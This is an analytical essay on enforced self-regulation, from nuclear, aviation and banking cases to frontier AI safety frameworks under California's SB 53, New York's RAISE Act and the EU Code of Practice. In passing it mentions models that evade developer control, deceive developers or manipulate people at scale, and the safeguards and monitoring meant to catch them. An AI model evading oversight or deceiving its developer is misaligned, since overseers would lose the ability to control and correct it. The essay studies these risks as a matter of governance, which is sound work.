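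A review of research on corporate crime, quoted in Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), concluded that single strategies have little or no deterrent effect and that a mixture of agency interventions probably has the greatest. This supports giving a regulator several tools, but not necessarily using them in the pyramid's order.

### Nuclear power and INPO

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president revealed them at a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

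The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities accepted oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each utility believed that another serious accident at any plant could finish the industry. A badly run plant therefore threatened all the others, so their chief executives had good reason to press its owner to improve. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also demanding more in those years, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO.

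INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a damning letter about its senior management, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had retired early.

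Rees compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to a gorilla in the closet. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could usually do its work without the NRC's intervention, but at Peach Bottom its pressure succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant. The case suggests that self-policing can work when companies suffer for one another's failures and a regulator is prepared to impose a severe sanction on a company that ignores industry pressure.

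### Aviation and the 737 MAX

In 1982, Braithwaite cited aviation as an industry that already had partial forms of enforced self-regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to choose these employees, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they answered to its managers. Eventually about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

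Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A panel of American and foreign aviation officials concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

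The employees acting for the FAA were also under pressure. A congressional investigation published in 2020 cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. Braithwaite had proposed an independent compliance group to prevent this kind of pressure. In December 2020 Congress moved in that direction by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals Boeing selects and prohibiting supervisors from interfering with their work.

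Delegation needs people inside the company who can object without fear of retaliation, and a regulator that knows enough to notice when they fail to object. The FAA was short of both, even though it could ground the aircraft, an unusually strong sanction at the top of its pyramid.

### Banking and the Hayne royal commission

Australia's financial regulator had the powers and information to act, but seldom went to court. A royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, spent 2018 investigating misconduct by banks and other financial companies. Some had charged customers, including a few who had died, for financial advice they never gave.

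Hayne found that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) typically began by asking how it could resolve a matter by agreement. In April 2018, for example, ASIC settled with two of the largest banks over fees for advice that customers had not received. As well as compensating customers, each bank agreed to make a community benefit payment of A$3 million. One of them, Commonwealth Bank, had made a profit of almost A$10 billion the year before.

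His final report, in 2019, recommended that ASIC start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach. It also said that infringement notices, a kind of on-the-spot fine, would rarely suit large companies except for administrative failings. This reverses the pyramid's presumption in favour of persuasion. A defender of Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that ASIC hadn't followed their advice, because it kept negotiating when it should have escalated. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory depends on the regulator being willing to escalate, which the theory can't ensure.

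ASIC became more willing to go to court for a time, and adopted the slogan "why not litigate?" It then lost a major case against Westpac over how the bank had assessed home loans, first in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. By 2021 it had dropped the slogan. A regulator that starts going to court should expect to lose some cases, and needs political support when it does.

### Starting with persuasion when the risk is catastrophic

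In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) collected the practical objections to the pyramid and added evidence from 50 interviews at Britain's environment department. They noted that in some industries, regulators and companies meet too rarely for a strategy that depends on repeated interaction. British fishing is an extreme example, because boats are always moving, catches can be landed in many places, and nobody can tell how many violations go undetected. Several agencies may also share responsibility for one problem, so companies don't know whose signals to follow.

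They also argued that working up the pyramid step by step may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, which may require a severe response at once. The 737 MAX is a good example. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA, which had already warned pilots, let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

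Braithwaite has since changed the theory in a way that partly answers this objection. As Baldwin and Black describe his later work, the regulator still begins by negotiating, but how it escalates depends on the company's motives and abilities. It uses deterrence against companies that calculate whether to comply, and revokes the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. Other scholars defend trying persuasion first wherever possible because people comply more willingly with a regulator they consider fair. Neither reply justifies waiting when lives are at immediate risk. If the law allows, the regulator can stop the dangerous activity first and negotiate the repair afterwards.

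According to Baldwin and Black, the legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that the pyramid ties punishment more to cooperation than to harm. A company that causes widespread damage and then cooperates may be punished lightly, while one that resists over a minor breach is punished severely. This matters more as the possible harm grows, because cooperating after a disaster is a poor reason for leniency if the law was meant to prevent the disaster.

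Baldwin and Black propose that regulators consider, besides whether a company cooperates, its way of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, how regulatory tools interact, whether the regime is working, and how all of these change. This describes the problems well but gives an official much less guidance than the pyramid about what to do next.

Even the simpler pyramid is hard to apply. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) point out in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* that the pyramid assumes inspectors can identify the right enforcement style, apply it, and control its side effects. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reports that front-line officials need guidance or training, because their extra discretion can otherwise lead to favouritism and inconsistent enforcement.

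### Why escalation stalls

Regulators may fail to climb the pyramid for many reasons. Baldwin and Black mention a lack of money, fear of the political consequences, courts that impose trivial fines, and officials who won't escalate until they have enough evidence for a prosecution. The highest sanction, such as revoking a major utility's licence, may also be too drastic to use.

Large companies benefit most from this. Bupa runs more Australian nursing homes than any other company, and inspectors found that 45 of its 72 homes failed health and safety standards, according to The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*. The regulator considered residents at serious risk in 22 homes, and 13 homes were under sanctions such as a ban on new residents. The regulator could act against Bupa by sanctioning individual homes without closing the whole company, but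 these sanctions had not prevented failures at most of its homes.

Even the NRC has hesitated to use the shutdown power it used at Peach Bottom. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. The inspection revealed that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner financial loss.

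Some critics object to negotiation itself. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, reports that the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that bargaining over compliance hides a conflict between business and the public. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was tripartism, which gives public interest groups a part in the negotiations. Critics cited by Baldwin and Black reply that these groups may disagree about whom they represent, or bring the process to a standstill.

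A regulator can also choose smaller targets than the whole company. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite 2022) builds on Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible should be held to account, including executives, divisions and auditors. Another option is to restrict a company's growth. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the plane at 38 a month. This cost Boeing money without depriving airlines of the planes they already had. In the criminal case over the earlier crashes, by contrast, prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken its 2021 settlement, but a judge dismissed the charge at the government's request in November 2025.

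### Cosmetic compliance

Enforced self-regulation relies on the company's internal compliance system, which may exist mainly to impress the regulator. For a 2006 article, Parker and Nielsen asked 999 companies whether they had each of 21 features of a good system for complying with competition and consumer law. Almost half had a quarter of the features or fewer, and only 6% had more than three quarters.

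| Feature | Companies that had it |
|---|---|
| A defined system for customer complaints | 91% |
| A written compliance policy | 45% |
| Written policies to protect whistleblowers | 43% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| Discipline of any employee for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

The features that might expose or punish a breach were mostly the rarest. Parker and Nielsen called the systems partial, symbolic and half-hearted, but they didn't think the regulator should give up on them. Companies the ACCC had investigated had more of the features, except those for handling complaints. Lawyers they interviewed said clients became interested in these systems after trouble with the regulator, partly because they hoped for a smaller penalty. A system adopted for that reason may still be cosmetic. Because the survey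 counted features, it can't settle whether these companies broke the law less often.

In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), Braithwaite, Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home regulation in the United States, Britain and Australia, and concluded that companies gaming the rules or going through the motions were a bigger obstacle than open defiance. The pyramid is better suited to defiance because regulators can see it. To catch a company that only appears to cooperate, inspectors have to check what its compliance staff actually do and whether managers listen to them.

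### When companies are few and one failure could be catastrophic

Some of these conditions are easier to meet in an industry with few companies. Baldwin and Black's worry that regulators and companies meet too rarely largely disappears, because a regulator can be present all the time. The NRC, for example, stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant. Familiarity also makes it easier to build the kind of relationship in which disapproval improved compliance at nursing homes, although it increases the danger that the regulator will become too sympathetic to the companies.

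A shared fear of disaster may also help self-regulation work, since one company's accident could bring harsh rules on the whole industry. But American nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by helping one another. Boeing, by contrast, was racing to match a new Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX. Frontier developers are closer to Boeing's position, since a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

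Having few companies in an industry doesn't make internal inspectors independent or compliance systems genuine, so the law has to provide for both. It also makes the strongest sanctions harder to use, because a regulator can close one plant among a hundred much more easily than one of the world's two main makers of large airliners. Regulators of such industries need sanctions that stop a particular product or activity and leave the rest of the company running.

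Tit-for-tat is also harder to use where catastrophe is possible, because it punishes only after a breach. If the first serious breach could be disastrous, the regulator has to act on lesser failures that haven't yet hurt anyone. The NRC did this at Peach Bottom, where the sleeping operators had not caused an accident. To do the same, a regulator must learn of such failures early and have the legal power to treat them as serious.

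## Who writes AI safety frameworks and who approves them

In Braithwaite's model, a company drafts its rules and an agency then approves them or sends them back. California, New York and the European Union all have some version of the drafting step, but none requires an official to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). To count as catastrophic, an incident must cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its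 developer or user.

The developer has to describe how it approaches ten topics:

- adopting national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
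- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff follow these processes
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

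The list covers many topics but sets no standard of quality. A developer must describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. It must also describe its approach to outside testing, and could meet that requirement by saying that it does very little.

New York's list is almost identical. The current text comes from a chapter amendment, a bill the governor and legislature agreed on to change the law soon after it was signed. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

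The bill that New York's legislature first passed went further. As ARI described it, the bill would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have used that standard to judge whether a framework was good enough. The amendment repealed the original text and included no similar standard.

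The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in both states. The provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duty to write a framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which companies choose whether to sign, and not from the Act itself.

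A signatory's framework has to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, justify them, and name the safeguards the company will apply at each tier. The company also estimates when its models will reach the next tier, explains what would trigger extra tests, and describes whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider. Three resemble California's. The fourth, which a framework in California could leave out, is harmful manipulation, such as a model that changes the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people.

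| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | No agency | No agency, unless the state's new AI office requires it | The AI Office, in full |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Grounds for withholding text from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
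| Does an official approve it? | No | No | No |
| Can the state punish a company for breaking it? | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through the Act's own duties |

In both states the developer decides what to redact. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to anyone. A developer might redact its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge on grounds of public safety. Neither the public nor any agency would then know how strict the threshold was, unless the Attorney General obtained the full text in an investigation. In the EU, officials see the full text, though the public may see very little of it.

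New York also requires large developers to register, though this falls short of approval. From January 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state's new AI office, DIGIT, had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the Act, the statement contains the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. DIGIT may adopt rules on further reporting and publication, including a rule that developers submit their frameworks, but the Act doesn't mention a power to reject them.

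### The EU's Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in a process organised by the AI Office. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

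The AI Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether a code covers the Act's duties. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission found the Code adequate, left the Board to give its own assessment, and left room for later changes. As adopted in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" across the EU. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes both provisions. An adequacy finding is therefore the weaker of two forms of approval, both of which apply to the common code and not to any company's framework.

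Companies that sign the Code can show compliance more easily. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", as IAPP reported. Under its guidelines, the Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the Code. Other companies have to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, as the Code itself states.

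The Code's first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, do not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories.

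Meta still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, if a provider of a model with systemic risk does not follow an approved code or meet a European technical standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026, through steps such as requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

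### Whether the EU's procedure amounts to ratification

The Commission has approved a general code, and the AI Office receives each signatory's framework. That falls short of ratification in Braithwaite's sense, because the Code leaves the most important choices to the company. It requires measurable risk tiers, for example, but the company sets the boundaries between them and decides how much risk to accept. The AI Office reads the framework, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. A common code that public authorities have endorsed is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite called coregulation.

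The EU still comes closer than either American state. The AI Office sees the whole framework, and the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what they promised. If officials think a framework is too lax, they can argue that the company is breaking the Act even though it is following its own rules. This amounts to a power to reject the framework after the company has adopted it, and perhaps after it has released the model. The effect of that power depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to use it.

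Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Commission has to assess Meta's specific measures. This is closer to ratification than the process for signatories is, but the Act doesn't require Meta to wait for the assessment before it releases a model.

California and New York have the enforcement part of Braithwaite's scheme without the approval part. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but no official has judged whether the framework is worth enforcing.

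### Precise and vague commitments in one framework

Only some of the wording in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was definite enough for a prosecutor to enforce. The framework set two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical". One test for the critical level in AI self-improvement was whether AI had produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and had sustained that pace for several months. People might disagree about what counts as a generation, but an outsider with the company's records could check the dates.

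The high level in biology and chemistry was vaguer. A model reached it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gave novices "meaningful" help to make a known threat. OpenAI promised that before releasing such a model it would have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group advised on what was sufficient, and the company's leadership decided. A prosecutor would have much the same trouble with this wording as with "true and fair" accounts.

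This version also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53, which came five months later, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law therefore turns existing promises into duties and also requires developers to address risks that a framework written only for the larger disasters would leave out.

### Do these laws reward weak promises?

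ARI objects that California's law doesn't require a company's commitments to be sufficient. A company could say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The objection is stronger when two developers behave identically but have made different commitments. One promises four weeks of outside testing for every new model, while the other promises outside testing "where appropriate". Under pressure to release, both allow two weeks. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, and its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording next time.

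Suppose a developer promises a level of safety *s* and provides a level *a*. It risks a penalty when *a* < *s*. It can remove that risk by raising *a*, which takes time and money, or by lowering *s*, which requires only redrafting its framework. An agency with the power to ratify frameworks would refuse any *s* below a minimum *m*, so a developer whose actual safety was below *m* could no longer remove the risk by redrafting.

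ARI's extreme case, a page announcing that the company does nothing, would probably fail in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Such a page would hardly fit that definition, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't publish a compliant framework. New York also requires detail, which makes an evasive answer even riskier. The more likely problem is a well-written framework with lax thresholds, which would meet both laws.

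Publishing frameworks offers some protection against lax ones, since researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare them. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A company that promised outside testing "where appropriate" would have to reveal how much took place. Readers could then criticise the company but not force it to do more.

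Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer therefore can't write a weak framework and tell customers that it has strict controls. The ban doesn't apply to a company that admits its promises are modest. It may also lead cautious lawyers to say less.

Developers probably gain little so far from making weak promises. Under California's $1 million cap on penalties, a large developer risks little by making a strict promise, and it may gain more by looking responsible to customers and recruits. Several companies published fairly detailed frameworks before any law required them to. But if a legislature raised the penalty enough to deter serious breaches, it would also give developers more reason to draft vaguely. Larger penalties therefore increase the need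 for someone to check the frameworks.

A defender of SB 53 can reply that nobody yet knows what a good framework looks like. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. The paper presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The lack of evidence is a good reason to begin without fixed standards, but a weaker reason to have no official review frameworks, since a reviewer could reject obviously poor ones while the evidence came in. California has given no agency that job. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law each year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

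### Proposals that would supply ratification

Braithwaite's worry about the number of rulebooks hardly applies, because few companies are large frontier developers. The harder problem is finding officials who can judge whether a framework is good.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Companies would work out how to comply under close oversight from regulators and outside experts, while governments worked quickly to build expertise. Specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, would follow as knowledge improved. Nobody would have to ratify a company's framework in advance, but a company could follow its own framework and still break the law, which would remove the incentive to make weak promises.

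The proposal assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. If they can't, both the proposal and ratification lose much of their appeal. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles are less certain for companies and more expensive to enforce than rules. A developer might spend months on safeguards before learning that the regulator considers them inadequate. The regulator might have to prove in court that a system wasn't "safe", against testimony from the company's own experts. Formal approval in advance would settle both questions sooner but delay releases.

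*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses the regulatory markets that Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would oversee AI developers. These regulators could pay for expertise that a public agency can't afford, and they would have a commercial reason to invent better methods. But they would also depend on the developers for income. If there were six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two clients, and losing one could halve its income. The government would have to notice when a regulator had become too lenient and revoke its licence, which would require some of the expertise it was relying on the regulators to provide.

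Hadfield's other proposal, first made in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, would help the government acquire that expertise. Developers would register their most advanced models with a national registry and confidentially disclose the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run, and what they knew about each model's abilities and dangers. Businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly stop a model's use by suspending its registration. Registration would not require a model to meet any standard, but officials who had read every developer's disclosures would be much better prepared to judge a framework than an office that had only names and addresses.

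Other proposals use licensed private verifiers, who would check a developer against a standard without taking over the rest of the regulator's work. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the Attorney General license such bodies. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm from their models. Illinois has made checks compulsory instead. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes these as audits of the safety practices behind frontier models. An audit can expose a company that ignores its framework, but it is less useful against a lax framework unless the auditor also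 has a standard for judging the framework itself.

Verifiers whom the developer chooses and pays have the same reason to be lenient as private regulators do. Legal protection for certified models may also prevent people harmed by those models from claiming compensation, and it gives the developer one less reason to do more than the certificate requires.

Official approval can also shield a company from lawsuits, depending on how the legislature writes the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked most of an injured patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company, although the same agency had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own requirements for medical devices, but not for drugs. A legislature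 that wanted official approval without the shield could therefore state in the law that approval is no defence. Companies would then have little reason to seek approval voluntarily, so it would have to be compulsory.

Such a clause would not protect against the agency's interest in defending its approval. Officials who approved a framework would share the blame if it proved too weak, so they might be slow to admit that it was. American aviation law deals with this partly by having one agency, the FAA, certify aircraft and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigate crashes.

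## Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

A developer that is about to break its safety framework can change the framework instead. Under enforced self-regulation, the change would have no effect until an agency ratified it. Frontier AI laws let the developer make the change without approval, so a prosecutor may find that the developer dropped a rule shortly before doing what the rule prohibited.

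### What the laws say about amendments

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rules. Neither state sets a standard for the justification, so a developer could write only that its competitors do less. California doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer initially decides whether a change is big enough to announce.

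The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for more:

| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review | At least once a year | Every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is failing |
| Reasons for a change | A public justification for each material modification | A changelog for every update, saying what changed and why |
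| Deadline | Publication within 30 days | Full text to the AI Office within five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Notice before the change | None | None |
| Can an official block the change? | No | No |
| Limit on weakening | None | The framework must stay "at least state-of-the-art" |

The EU review must also list any times the company didn't follow its framework and give the reasons. The "state-of-the-art" requirement is the only one of these rules that limits what an amendment can contain, but it partly depends on what other companies do. If all the leading developers dropped the same safeguard, each could argue that the state of the art no longer included it.

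None of these texts specifies which version of a framework governs conduct that spans a change. The natural reading is that a company must follow the version in force at the time, so a later amendment doesn't excuse an earlier breach. It is less clear when a new version comes into force. Suppose a Californian developer relaxes a testing rule on March 1, releases a model under the relaxed rule on March 5, and publishes the change on March 30. The Attorney General could argue that the release broke the framework, because the old version was the only one the public could read. The developer could reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish a change it has already made. The statute doesn't settle this, but the developer would at least have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, and leaving the old framework online might count as a misleading statement.

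Both states appear to let a developer weaken a commitment just before it would bind. For example, if tests suggest that a model will soon cross a danger threshold, the developer can legally raise the threshold and explain why. The framework must still cover every required topic, including how the developer updates it. If the framework requires board approval for changes, changing it without that approval would be a breach. In the EU, a weakened framework could also violate the AI Act's separate duty to reduce systemic risk.

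### How the frameworks have changed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks. Three of them made these changes in 2025 and early 2026:

| Date | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | No release if the risk left after safeguards is above "medium" | Release of "high" capability models if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
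| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard for more dangerous models covers theft by insiders | Standard leaves out insiders with lasting access to systems that process model weights |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if adequate safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause, but regular risk reports and provisions for outside review |

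Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier limit of "medium risk". The change was smaller than this contrast suggests. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already have met it. But the old framework described what "medium" meant, while the new one lets the company's leadership decide which safeguards are sufficient.

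OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. In the old framework, the worst case was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said the category didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

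In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), just before the commitment would have applied. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. SB 53 wasn't yet law, but it would have allowed the change and let Anthropic publish its reasons as late as three weeks after the release.

The following February, Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Model Republic reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had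 made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht anticipated this in 2024, arguing that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors paying for training wouldn't accept the cost. Karnofsky's account supports them, but it also identifies a problem that would remain even if a law made the promise permanent. A company that runs its own tests has a reason to find its model safe when the alternative is a costly pause. Independent testing would reduce that pressure while keeping the commitment to pause.

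OpenAI has kept a pause rule, but it can end a pause by finishing its own document. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. An outsider can't easily tell whether this satisfied the rule, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework.

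### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks allow the company to relax its safeguards without amending the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

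Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the July 8, 2026 version. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

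The argument for these clauses is that holding back a model does little for safety when an equally dangerous one is already available. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than others. If anyone can use a rival's model to design a weapon, withholding a second model may not prevent much. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger however many similar models exist.

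A company that uses such a clause is still following its framework, which is the main difficulty for an enforcer. Because the framework's wording hasn't changed, it is unclear whether California's duty to publish a modification applies. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that the company misjudged the rival's model or the overall risk, and the rival would hold much of the evidence. The clauses could also set off a chain reaction, with one careless release allowing several other developers to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this down but not prevent it.

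### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that this was the first release it was treating as "high" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at the high level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that skipping them would have breached California law.

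The disputed clause is in a table of risks and safeguards. For high cyber capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions. The risk column describes models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

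The Midas Project read the high rating as enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

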